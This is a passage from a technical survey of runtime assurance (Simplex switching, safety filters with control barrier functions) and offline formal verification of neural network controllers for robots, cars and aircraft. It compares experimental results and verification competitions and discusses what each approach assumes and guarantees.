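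On this track, Simplex with the learned controllers was barely faster than the fallback alone. In 12.45 seconds at 0.5 m/s, the fallback drives about six metres. The straight sections were only 7.5 or 10 metres long, so a switch at one corner left the fallback in control for most of the way to the next. On a gently curved track, the fully trained controller averaged 0.543 m/s with Simplex and 0.544 m/s without, so the learned controller probably drove nearly all the time.

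A conventional controller without Simplex did better on the cornered track than any of these combinations, averaging 0.949 m/s and straying at most 0.734 metres. The experiment shows that Simplex can contain a bad controller, but it gives little reason to use a learned one for this task.

### Proving the region in two stages

In 2026, Jäger and colleagues replaced the sampled region with one computed from sets. The new robot can drive at up to 1.5 m/s and also has to stay within one metre of its path. Its state consists of the sideways distance e from the path and the angle θ between its heading and the path's direction:

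e′ = v sin θ,  θ′ = ω − vκ cos θ/(1 − κe).

Here v is the speed, ω is the turning rate and κ is the curvature of the path, which is one divided by the radius of the bend. The method has two stages at design time and one during operation:

1. A program finds a core region by contraction analysis, which shows that neighbouring trajectories move closer together under the fallback. It tries several ellipsoid shapes and looks for the largest ellipsoid in which it can prove contraction for every curvature in the allowed range.
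2. The program divides the curvatures into narrow ranges. For each range, it computes the fallback's reachable set over 3.5 seconds, starting from a cell that contains the whole state space. If this set stays within one metre of the path and enters the core region, the program stores the cell as recoverable. Otherwise it splits the cell and tries again, up to ten splits deep.
3. While the robot drives, the decision module fits a circle to the nearby part of the path to estimate the curvature. It predicts the state to which the untrusted command will lead and checks whether this state lies in the stored regions for all the curvatures it expects.

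Like the 2014 algorithm, the second stage follows the fallback until it reaches an ellipsoid, but it does so in advance. It represents sets by Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an error interval. Taylor models can follow curved sets, which limits the wrapping effect that made the 2014 boxes grow. Analysing one version of the fallback took about 100 minutes on a laptop.

The argument for the third step is incomplete. Each stored cell has a proof for paths whose curvature stays within one range. If a left-hand bend turns into a right-hand one during a recovery, the robot may have moved to a state where the second range's proof no longer applies. Checking both regions at the start doesn't exclude this. A full proof would have to allow the curvature to change during the recovery.

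### Choosing among several fallbacks

The 2026 design can also use more than one fallback. Jäger and colleagues analysed 24 versions of a path tracker and kept two, with target speeds of 1 and 1.5 m/s. The slower one can recover from more states, and the faster one usually returns to the path sooner.

The decision module allows a command from the untrusted controller if at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, it can change from the slower fallback to the faster one once the robot has entered the faster one's region. It only changes to a fallback with a shorter maximum recovery time, so it cannot alternate between them. The untrusted controller resumes control as soon as the robot is back in the core region.

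The researchers tested the design by fault injection, using a path tracker as the untrusted controller and reversing its turning commands for three seconds. In 4,000 simulated runs with the equations used for the proof, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from its path, even when the path's curvature changed. Having both fallbacks available let the untrusted controller deviate slightly further before the module switched, an average of 0.439 metres compared with 0.406 for the slower fallback alone and 0.392 for the faster one.

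In these tests, the rule predicted the state one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead. The same rule failed on the physical robot, which in the worst case ended up 11.44 metres from its path. Jäger and colleagues then predicted further ahead. The table adds up their results on circular paths with three radii.

| Prediction | Slower fallback: violations / interventions | Faster fallback: violations / interventions | Both: violations / interventions |
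|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period (0.05 s) | 10 / 16 | 9 / 20 | 8 / 12 |
| 5 periods (0.25 s) | 13 / 24 | 14 / 18 | 9 / 16 |
| 10 periods (0.5 s) | 0 / 41 | 0 / 45 | 3 / 43 |
| 15 periods (0.75 s) | 0 / 25 | 0 / 21 | 0 / 24 |

The model assumes that the robot reaches the commanded speed and turning rate at once and that its wheels never slip. A real robot keeps moving in the wrong direction for a while after the fallback takes over. Predicting further ahead compensates for this by making the module switch earlier, but the researchers found how far ahead to predict by trial and error. If the 70 interventions at 15 periods were independent, they would still be compatible with a violation rate of about 4 per cent. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding wheel slip, delays and acceleration limits to the model, so that the proof would determine the margin.

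With a 10-period prediction, each fallback was safe on its own, but combining them led to violations when the system switched directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. A second fallback therefore adds another decision that can go wrong when the model is inaccurate.

The group also used a neural network trained to imitate a human operator to drive the robot along an urban test track. With a prediction of 12 periods, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path in three runs. Apart from false alarms at the start and end of the route, the fallbacks intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. This is much shorter than a fixed wait of 12.45 seconds, although the robot, network and route also differed.

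Over 81,749 decisions on the physical robot, the module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The worst case used about 8 per cent of the 50-millisecond control period but was almost 150 times as long as the average, and the researchers call for a formal timing analysis to explain the difference. The measurements come from a desktop-class Intel processor, so a small embedded chip would need longer.

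### Adding proofs and repairs after deployment

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, combined offline and online proofs. Their system starts with a region proved safe in advance and enlarges it where the untrusted controller tries to go. The 2014 algorithm discards each result after use, but this system stores successful proofs, so it needs fewer new ones over time.

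In the simplest example, a variable x has to stay between −3 and 8, and the proved region initially runs from −1 to 2. The untrusted controller proposes a command that would take x to 4. The program computes where the fallback would take x from there, finds that x returns to the proved region, and adds the new states to that region. When the untrusted controller later proposes a command that would take x to 6, the proof fails because the fallback would let x keep rising past 8. The program then searches for a list of commands that leads back to the proved region. It finds "down, down", verifies it, and adds it to the fallback as a patch.

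The method also handles requirements with deadlines. In a simulation of two connected water tanks, a level that fell below 0.12 metres had to return to at least 0.3 metres within 30 time units. When the untrusted controller never added water, the fallback intervened just in time to meet each deadline.

In a larger study, a simulated car drove around simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. If it touched the kerbs, it had to leave them within two time units. Computing the initial region took about 20 minutes. During the drive, an ordinary switching test took about 10 milliseconds, and an extension proof took less than a second. The car needed many extension proofs in the first lap, but later only about 40 per lap.

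Larger extensions required fewer proofs but failed more often. Over 7.5 laps with no initial region, the smallest setting produced 2,945 successful extensions and 123 fallback interventions. The largest produced 803 extensions and 268 interventions.

Repairs took much longer. Ten simulated laps with automatic repair took 4 hours on the Spielberg track and 18 hours on Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend making repairs in a simulator before deployment. Proofs that take longer than a control period can also run in the background while the fallback controller drives. The model of the car allowed its speed to change instantly and divided its heading into 36 directions. The proofs apply to this simplified model, and a real car would need a more detailed one.

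### Changing a command instead of replacing it

Instead of handing control to a fallback, a safety filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible. In every control period, it solves the problem

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over all commands u in U, subject to ∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −γh(x).

u₀ is the untrusted command, U is the set of commands that the actuators can carry out, and f(x, u) is the rate of change of the plant's state. The expression ∇h(x)·f(x, u) is the rate at which h would change under the command u. The constraint is therefore the second condition for a barrier certificate, applied to the command itself. The function h is called a control barrier function if, for every state where h is zero or positive, at least one command in U satisfies the constraint.

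For the car and the wall, the constraint becomes

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

At 1.5 m/s with b = 1.5 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, the filter limits the acceleration to 0.75 m/s² when the car is 3 metres from the wall. At 2.25 metres the car may hold its speed but not accelerate, at 1.5 metres it must brake at half strength, and at 0.75 metres it must brake fully. A Simplex system would let the same car coast to 0.825 metres and then brake fully. The filter acts earlier and more gently than Simplex, though a larger γ makes it act later and more sharply.

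Filters are attractive mainly because of this gradual correction. The untrusted controller keeps as much influence as safety allows, and there is no dwell time after an intervention. Yang and colleagues mention such a method by Li Wang, Aaron Ames and Magnus Egerstedt for teams of mobile robots, but consider it less flexible than Simplex because it relies on a single controller.

Jäger and colleagues raise several objections to filters. When the command enters the plant's equations linearly, the filter's optimization problem is a convex quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. For other plants the problem may be non-convex, which makes it difficult to guarantee that the solver will finish on time. The problem may also have no solution, for instance when two constraints conflict or the actuators are too weak, and the filter then has no safe command to issue.

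The first of these objections does not apply to the Freiberg robot's model, in which both the speed and the turning rate enter linearly. A filter for that model would solve a convex problem with only two unknowns. The designer can also prevent the problem from becoming infeasible by taking h from a barrier certificate for a fallback that respects the actuator limits. The fallback's command then always satisfies the constraint, and the filter can use it if the solver runs late. In the car example, the fallback is full braking. This method covers only one certificate at a time, so two separately designed constraints may still conflict, for example when a car has to brake for a wall while another car is close behind it.

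Another objection is chattering, in which small changes in the measured state make the filter alter its command rapidly, which can wear out actuators and make the motion uneven. With γ = 10 per second and a speed of 0.1 m/s, an error of one centimetre in the car's distance changes the acceleration limit by 1.5 m/s², enough to go from coasting to full braking. With γ = 1, the change is only 0.15 m/s², but a car moving at 1.5 m/s then has to stop coasting at a distance of 2.25 metres instead of 0.9. A designer therefore has to balance smoothness against conservatism, much as a Simplex designer does when setting the margin for returning control. Jäger and colleagues didn't test a filter on their robot, so their experiments don't show which method would have moved it more smoothly.

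Finding a control barrier function for a nonlinear plant with limited actuators remains an open problem. Finding the fallback's recoverable region for a Simplex design is similarly difficult, but the designer can store that region as a list of cells, as in the 2026 Freiberg design. A control barrier function filter needs a function with a usable rate of change at every point. Where such a function is available, both methods can use it. Mehmood and colleagues used control barrier functions to define both the fallback controller and the switching rule in a Simplex design for groups of vehicles.

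## Proving the neural controller before deployment, 2017 to 2026

Simplex systems and safety filters guard against a neural network's mistakes while the plant is running. The alternative is to prove before deployment that the network will keep the plant safe by itself.

Several people have worked on both runtime assurance and proving controllers safe before deployment. Bak wrote nnenum, a program that proves properties of neural networks, and Taylor Johnson's group at Vanderbilt develops another, NNV. Bak and Johnson are the general chairs of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such programs. Musau, who led the reachability experiments on the small car, wrote the paper *NNV* (2020) with Bak, Johnson and five others.

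### A safe network and a safe machine

Most of these programs analyse a network alone and try to prove that every input in one set produces an output in another set. For a car approaching a wall, the property might be that the network commands full braking whenever the wall is less than one metre away. The car can still crash when the network satisfies this property, because a car travelling at 2 m/s and braking at 1.5 m/s² needs 1.33 metres to stop. Ivanov and colleagues make the general point that a safe network does not imply a safe system.

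Closed-loop verification includes the plant. It starts from a set that contains every state in which the machine might begin, and repeats the following steps for each control period:

1. Work out which sensor readings the network could receive from the states in the set.
2. Pass these readings through the network to find every command it could issue.
3. Compute the plant's reachable set for one period with the command held constant, and compare it with the unsafe set.
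4. Use the states at the end of the period as the starting set for the next one.

The third step is the same kind of computation that the 2014 algorithm performs while the plant runs. The second step is new and requires a method for computing a network's outputs for a whole set of inputs at once.

### Star sets

NNV and nnenum do this with star sets. A star set consists of a centre c, some basis vectors v₁ to vₘ, and linear constraints on the coefficients that multiply them:

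{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Cα ≤ d }.

As a star set, for example, the interval from −1 to 2 has centre 0.5, the single basis vector 1.5 and the constraint −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. In two or more dimensions, a star set can have slanted sides, unlike the boxes of the 2014 algorithm.

A layer of a network first multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b. For a star set, the program only has to replace c by Wc + b and each vᵢ by Wvᵢ, and the constraints stay the same. According to *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), this takes less computation than the same operation on a polyhedron described by its faces.

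Next, each neuron applies a nonlinear function. In many networks this is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The ReLU therefore changes nothing if a neuron's input is positive throughout the set, and it outputs zero if the input is negative throughout. The analysis is difficult when the input's range includes both signs.

Suppose the input x can be anywhere from −1 to 2, so that x = 0.5 + 1.5α. It crosses zero at α = −1/3. The exact method splits the set there:

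- With the added constraint α ≤ −1/3, x is negative or zero, and the output is 0.
- With the added constraint α ≥ −1/3, the output is x itself, which ranges from 0 to 2.

The result is exact, but the program now has two sets to pass through the rest of the network.

The approximate method keeps one set. As *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) explains, it introduces a new variable for the output and confines it to a triangle. Here the new variable β must satisfy

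β ≥ 0, β ≥ x, and β ≤ ⅔(x + 1).

On a graph of output against input, the triangle has corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). It contains both branches of the true function, but also impossible pairs, such as an input of 0 with an output of ⅔.

The triangle still preserves much of the relation between input and output. If a later neuron computes the output minus the input, the true result lies between 0 and 1, and the triangle gives the same range. A box records only the separate ranges, −1 to 2 for the input and 0 to 2 for the output, so it gives −2 to 3.

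### Why the error and the number of sets grow

The approximation loses information when several neurons depend on one another. If two neurons receive the same x and a later one subtracts their outputs, the true difference is always zero. But the approximation gives each neuron its own new variable. When x is 0, each variable can be anywhere from 0 to ⅔, so the computed difference ranges from −⅔ to ⅔. Later layers can enlarge such errors.

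Splitting avoids the error, since both neurons are positive or negative together, but each split can double the number of sets. The small lidar network from the 2022 car experiments has 128 neurons in its two hidden layers, which in principle allows 2¹²⁸ combinations of positive and negative neurons, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The real number is usually far smaller because no input can produce most of these combinations. If a network has only one input, for instance, 128 neurons in its first layer can cut the input range into at most 129 pieces.

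Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, note that neural network verification is NP-complete. An algorithm that verified every ReLU network in polynomial time would therefore do the same for every problem in NP, and nobody knows whether one exists. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include test problems that encode logical formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each network can produce a particular output exactly when its formula can be true, so verifying the network also determines whether the formula can be true.

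Practical programs combine fast and exact methods. NNV first simulates the network on sample inputs to look for a violation. If it finds none, it tries a rough approximation, then a tighter one, and finally splits the set exactly if time allows. The speed of exact methods depends heavily on how they represent sets. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) gave an exact method using unions of polyhedra. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), the exact star method was on average over 70 times faster than a polyhedra-based method on networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

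### Closing the loop

When the plant joins the computation, the program must also remember how each command depends on the state that produced it. Take a trolley whose distance x from the centre of a track changes at the commanded speed u. A network with two neurons computes

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x),

which is just −x. With a control period of half a second, the trolley's distance from the centre halves in every period.

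Suppose that x starts between −1 and 1 metre. A program that passes on only the range of u, from −1 to 1 m/s, must allow for a trolley at 1 metre moving outwards at full speed. It computes a range of ±1.5 metres after one period and about ±58 metres after ten, when the real trolley is within a millimetre of the centre. Star sets avoid this because the state and the command share the same coefficients. Even with the triangle approximation, the computed range halves in every period, as the real range does.

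This works especially well for linear plants, where computing the next state under a command held for one period is another matrix multiplication. A nonlinear plant needs a further over-approximation in every period, and the resulting error carries into the network's input in the next period.

The sets also become more complicated or more numerous. If the approximate method adds 40 variables in each of 50 periods, the final star set has 2,000 more variables than the first. If the exact method splits every set in two once per period, it has over a billion sets after 30 periods.

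### Proofs for a lidar-driven car, 2020

Ivanov and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested closed-loop verification on an F1/10 car steered by a neural network using lidar. The car drove around a square loop of corridors at constant throttle, reaching a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. Ten times a second, the network chose a steering angle of up to 15 degrees.

In the group's lidar model, a ray that meets a wall at an angle φ from the perpendicular travels d/cos φ, where d is the car's distance from the wall. For a wall 0.75 metres away, a one-degree error in the car's heading changes the length of a ray at 10 degrees by about 2 millimetres, but a ray at 80 degrees by 47 centimetres. If the car's position is uncertain, a ray near a corner might hit either of two walls, and the program has to follow both possibilities.

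The networks used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. The group's program, Verisig, converted each network into a hybrid system and used another program, Flow*, to compute the reachable sets. The aim was to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one turn and reach roughly the middle of the next corridor. The car could start anywhere in a range 20 centimetres wide. To limit the error, the researchers divided this range into intervals of 0.5 centimetres, or smaller ones if the proof failed, and verified each separately.

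They trained 12 networks with 21 lidar rays, using two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and its successor TD3. Verisig proved ten of them safe. The researchers then ran each network on the real car, ten times with most reflective surfaces in the corridors covered and ten times with the corridors unmodified. The table totals the results for each group of three networks.

| Training and hidden layers | Networks proved safe | Average hours per interval | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, unmodified |
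|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 2 × 64 neurons | 2 of 3 | 1.1–1.6 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DDPG, 2 × 128 neurons | 2 of 3 | 4.5–4.7 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3, 2 × 64 neurons | 3 of 3 | 1.3–2.4 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3, 2 × 128 neurons | 3 of 3 | 3.8–6.4 | 27 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

One of the larger DDPG networks needed intervals of 0.2 centimetres, so its proof was split into 100 parts. The proof covered seven seconds of driving and took about 19 days of processor time, though the machine had 80 cores and could work on many parts at once. The network accounted for only 5 to 20 per cent of the computing time, and most of the rest was spent on the models of the car and its lidar.

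A full scan from the car's lidar has 1,081 rays, but verification became too hard with far fewer. With 41 rays, Verisig finished 98 of the 100 parts for one smaller network, and the researchers stopped the last two parts after 24 hours. Verisig could not verify a larger network with 41 rays, or a network of either size with 61.

On the real car, the ten networks with proofs crashed in 10 of 100 runs with the shiny surfaces covered and in 36 of 100 in the unmodified corridors, where one network crashed in all ten of its runs. The proofs were valid for a lidar that measures every distance correctly, but when a shiny surface reflects a ray away, the lidar registers open space where there is a wall. The group reproduced this in simulation by removing five rays near the turn. Four networks that Verisig had proved safe then finished without a crash in only 24 to 83 per cent of simulations.

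Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the surfaces were covered. Their runs give little support for this, because the two networks without a proof did at least as well as the verified ones, with 19 safe runs out of 20. Because the verification relies on over-approximation, a failed proof doesn't show that a network is dangerous.

How hard each network was to verify may have been more informative. In the unmodified corridors, the seven networks that Verisig could verify with half-centimetre intervals were safe in 52 of 70 runs, compared with 12 of 30 for the three that needed smaller intervals. Needing smaller intervals indicates that a network reacts more strongly to small changes in its input. But six of the seven were trained with TD3, so the training algorithm could also explain the difference.

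The group tried and failed to train networks that could handle missing rays. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) studies the same car again and treats the reflected rays as adversarial noise.

### Closed-loop results in 2026

Since 2019, developers of closed-loop verifiers have compared their programs each year in a category of ARCH, a competition for verifying continuous and hybrid systems. Four programs took part in 2026. NNV, which had competed in earlier years, did not, although members of Johnson's group led the report.

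Sasaki and colleagues ran the programs on one server with a 64-core processor. The table shows some of their results for three of the programs. It gives hidden layers as the number of layers times the number of neurons in each.

| Plant | State variables | Hidden layers | Control periods | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
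| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Robot and obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Robot and obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Docking spacecraft | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | no proof | not reported | no proof |

The fourth program, immrax, assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of once per period, so it analyzes a different system and can reach a different result. A pendulum controller that the other three programs proved safe violated its specification under immrax's assumption.

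The two robot controllers have the same size and task, but developers trained one on sets of states instead of single states. CORA verified that controller about 180 times faster than the other. Training a network to be easier to verify can therefore help more than using a faster verification program.

For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach found a proof only for a starting range a hundredth as wide in each of six variables, or a trillionth of the original volume.

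A pole balanced on a moving cart was also hard to verify, because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds. A ten-second proof therefore covers 500 control periods, and error can build up in each. Only CORA succeeded, in 227 seconds, and only with each starting range reduced to 40 per cent of its original width. Because there are four variables, the reduced set has about 2.6 per cent of the original set's volume.

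Nobody has fully solved the docking problem. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear safety condition, under which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. That may not be the only cause, since CORA's developers found that the reachable set they computed grew extremely large over time even though the simulated spacecraft remained stable.

The programs can also prove that a controller is unsafe. Three of them found that a network flying a simulated aircraft with 12 state variables breaks its limits.

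The programs in the competition solved nearly the same problems in 2026 as in 2025. JuliaReach became much faster on some of them, cutting one proof for a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The competition's networks have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. They receive the plant's state directly, so these results don't show whether programs can now handle more lidar rays than Verisig did in 2020.

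### Networks alone

Programs that leave out the plant can analyse much larger networks. In VNN-COMP 2026, the main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. Its 18 problems had an average time limit of 20 minutes.

| Program | Developers | Place among 13 | Problems solved |
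|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and others | 1 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | Bak's group | 2 | 3,108 |
| NNV | Johnson's group | 5 | 1,991 |
| n2v | Johnson's group | 8 | 1,677 |
| nnenum | Bak's group | 11 | 1,378 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of the problems. It bounds each neuron from above and below by linear functions instead of using star sets, and it handles many cases at once on a graphics processor. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits a neuron or the input range into cases and bounds each case again.

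Star sets alone are no longer competitive at this scale. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked NNV fifth and nnenum sixth out of seven in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Both run their star-set computations on CPUs. Vibecheck, a newer tool, combines star sets with linear bounds, splitting and other methods. Bak and Doug Wehbe built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

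Proofs about large networks can still be narrow, because many of the properties concern tiny changes to one image. In one set of problems, the program has to prove that the network still recognises an object when the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Even such narrow properties can be too hard to prove. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, and 5 per cent were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

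Verifiers also contain bugs. The 2026 organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, one from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Rounding errors complicate the checks, and in 2025 some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. A long-term goal is to make every verifier output a proof that a separate checker can test.

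Kaulen and colleagues describe a way to replace the millions of possible images from a controller's camera with a few variables. Researchers trained a second network to generate the view from a taxiing aircraft, given its sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. They joined this generator to the controller to form a single network with four inputs. A proof about the joined network covers the images the generator can produce, but not every image a real camera might take.

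### Certificates that replace the time steps

Some VNN-COMP problems use the same trick to prove facts about the closed loop without following it period by period. In one, researchers trained a controller for a simulated drone together with a Lyapunov function V, the kind of function used in the 1990s to keep the pendulum inside its ellipsoid. They also trained a small network to imitate the drone's motion. Together, these form one ReLU network with six inputs and 275 parameters, and the verifier must prove that V decreases at each step.

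Each problem in the competition covers only a ring between two values of V, so proving that the drone stays in a region V < c would require enough rings to fill the region. The proof would also apply only to the network that models the drone, unless someone bounded the difference between that network and the real drone.

Another set of problems uses networks as safety certificates, similar to barrier certificates, for plants with two to six state variables. The verifier has to prove the two corresponding conditions for every state in a bounded space, instead of only in the neighbourhood of one image, but the networks have just 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of VGG-16.

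## What runtime assurance and offline proof each assume and guarantee

So far, programs have proved neural controllers safe in a closed loop only when the networks were fairly small. The usual argument for runtime assurance starts from this difficulty:

1. Nobody can prove that a large neural network will keep a plant safe.
2. Engineers can prove that a small fallback controller will do so from a known set of states.
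3. The decision module sees the plant's actual state, so it can switch to the fallback while recovery is still possible.
4. The plant therefore stays safe whatever the network does.

*A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) develops this argument for the US Air Force. It lists flight problems that can be solved only at run time, such as unexpected encounters with other vehicles and untested system modes.

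Their switching rule generalises the one-period test. Let X_B be the fallback's recoverable region and τ the reaction time, which includes all computing and communication delays. Let X_A(x, τ) be the set of states that the plant can reach from its current state x within that time under the untrusted controller. The untrusted controller may continue as long as

X_A(x, τ) ⊆ X_B.

To apply the rule, a designer needs models of the plant, the fallback, the computer's timing, the sensor noise and the untrusted controller. The four-line argument therefore omits the premises that the plant model is right and that the check finishes on time. Needing a model of the untrusted controller also seems to contradict the claim that its behaviour does not matter. The original Simplex design avoided this problem by allowing for every command the actuator could carry out, and later designs test the command that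 has just arrived.

### Whether large networks are beyond proof

Musau and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most formal techniques could not handle networks as large as those in state-of-the-art systems. Verifiers can now prove narrow properties of very large networks, but most formal techniques still cannot handle large networks that control a plant. Better tools could change that.

The safety argument does not depend on the network being unverifiable, because a Simplex system would also protect a plant from a verifiable network. Whether the network can be verified only helps engineers decide if the protection is worth adding. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller meets the requirements or when engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. The extra components cost money, need certification, can fail and give attackers more targets.

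### When no safe fallback exists

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stay safe by stopping, as a car on an empty track can. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a fallback in which the aircraft repeatedly flies a circle in clear airspace. At 50 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the circle has a radius of about 440 metres, so the clear airspace must be nearly 900 metres across. The fallback works only until the fuel runs out.

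A spacecraft can drift around another in an ellipse without using its engine. However, a slight disturbance moves it off that path, so the fallback also needs a controller that steers it back.

In traffic, there may be no safe action. Clark and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. A left turn prevents a conflict from some relative positions, a right turn does from others, and in some positions neither works. If two cars travelling at 30 m/s brake equally hard, but the rear driver starts one second later, the gap between them shrinks by 30 metres. Braking is therefore a safe fallback for the front car only if the rear car is more than 30 metres behind, and the front car does not control this distance.

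One response is to give the system more than one manoeuvre to choose from. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft collision avoidance system that considers nine and can wait to intervene until only one would still work. Another response is to assume limits on how other vehicles behave, but then the guarantee holds only if they stay within those limits.

Mehmood and colleagues check each of the fallback's plans at run time, so the fallback does not have to be proved safe in advance. But their check needs a known model of the system, which in traffic would have to include the other vehicles, and it cannot find a safe plan when none exists.

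### When a network estimates the state

The decision module uses measurements, which in a self-driving car may come from a neural network that detects obstacles in camera images. The module then depends on the accuracy of that network, even though it is meant to protect against errors by another network, the learned controller.

The earlier car, approaching a wall at 1.5 m/s, may continue under the untrusted controller only if the wall is at least 0.93 metres away. If the wall is 0.85 metres away but a network estimates 1 metre, the module allows another period of full acceleration. The car is then 0.77 metres from the wall and moving at 1.6 m/s, and it needs 0.85 metres to stop. Even if the fallback brakes fully from then on, the car hits the wall at about 0.5 m/s.

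If the error can never exceed 0.15 metres, the designer can add this amount to the switching distance. For a network, however, a test set reveals only the errors the network made on it, and no margin helps if the network fails to detect the wall.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) addresses this problem by allowing the monitor and the fallback to use only data that have passed through a trusted component called the input manager. The input manager rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, and compares independent measurements with known models of how the aircraft moves. A wrong but plausible value can still pass. For example, a range check would accept the readings from Ivanov's car when shiny surfaces made a wall look like open space.

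Monitors that avoid learned components rely on simpler perception methods, which may perform much worse. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck and derive conditions under which a monitor may use a network's output without losing its safety guarantee.

A simple case shows that this is possible in principle. If the car brakes whenever either a verified detector or a network reports an obstacle, a mistake by the network can cause unnecessary braking but cannot prevent braking for an obstacle that the verified detector reports. Letting the network overrule an alarm is harder to justify, because its mistake could then allow a dangerous command.

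### When the plant model is wrong

Hobbs and colleagues state that a safety guarantee becomes invalid when the real plant deviates significantly from its model. A more detailed model does not always help, since it can take a lot of work and still predict less accurately than a simpler one. The standard approach is to include a bounded disturbance in the model, as in the earlier wet-floor example.

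The designer then has to choose the bounds. If the car's brakes might deliver anything from 1.2 to 1.5 m/s², the switching distance at 1.5 m/s increases from 0.93 to 1.14 metres. Bounds that are too narrow may exclude the real car's behaviour, but widening them leaves the untrusted controller less room to operate.

Clark and colleagues argue that a monitor should also check during operation whether its model is correct. ModelPlex, a method that turns proofs about a model into run-time checks, can do this by comparing successive measurements with the motion the model allows. But some errors in the model cannot be detected until the fallback acts. For example, if a car has not braked since it drove onto ice, its measurements don't show how well it can brake there.

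### When the check finishes late

The reaction time must be predictable, but Clark and colleagues list many things that make it vary, including memory caches, drifting clocks, interrupts and hardware faults.

Timing is not compositional, so programs that meet their deadlines separately may miss them when they run together. Adding a monitor to a certified aircraft can therefore raise the question of whether the whole system needs to be certified again.

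The best way to keep slow checks from compromising safety is to count any check that misses its deadline as failed, as the 2014 algorithm and Mehmood's design do.

### Safe whatever the network does

Runtime assurance gives a strong guarantee when its assumptions hold. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory where people upload programs to drive a group of small robots. Checking every program in advance would take too long, so a safety filter changes any command that could cause a collision. The laboratory suits this method well because overhead cameras track every robot in a fixed arena of 12 by 14 feet, and a very simple model describes how the robots move.

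"Safe" here means only that the plant avoids the unsafe states the designer has listed. If someone uploads a useless program, the robots will not collide, but they will not accomplish anything either. The physical Vanderbilt car never crashed, but its learned controllers did little of the driving.

Choosing what to monitor is also difficult. Clark and colleagues distinguish the property the system must guarantee, such as "the car never hits the wall", from the property the monitor tests, which must fail early enough for the system to recover. In 2013 they knew of no general method for deriving one from the other.

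### What an offline proof covers

An offline proof, completed before the plant runs, covers every starting state in a stated set and every disturbance the model allows. It needs no fallback, switching rule or computing time during operation. It can also show that the network is useful, if the specification requires the plant to reach a goal by a deadline. These advantages depend on several assumptions.

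Offline proof needs a model of the sensors because the program has to calculate what readings the network will receive in each state. If that model is wrong, the proof may not apply to the real machine, as the crashes of Ivanov's car in corridors with shiny surfaces showed.

*Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) notes that reachability computations need small starting regions and short horizons to succeed. A run-time check has an advantage because it starts from a new measurement every period. An error of 0.1 m/s in a car's speed changes its predicted position by half a centimetre over 0.05 seconds, but by 70 centimetres over seven seconds if nothing corrects it. The network's steering and braking may correct such errors, but an offline program has to trace each correction through the sensor model and the network.

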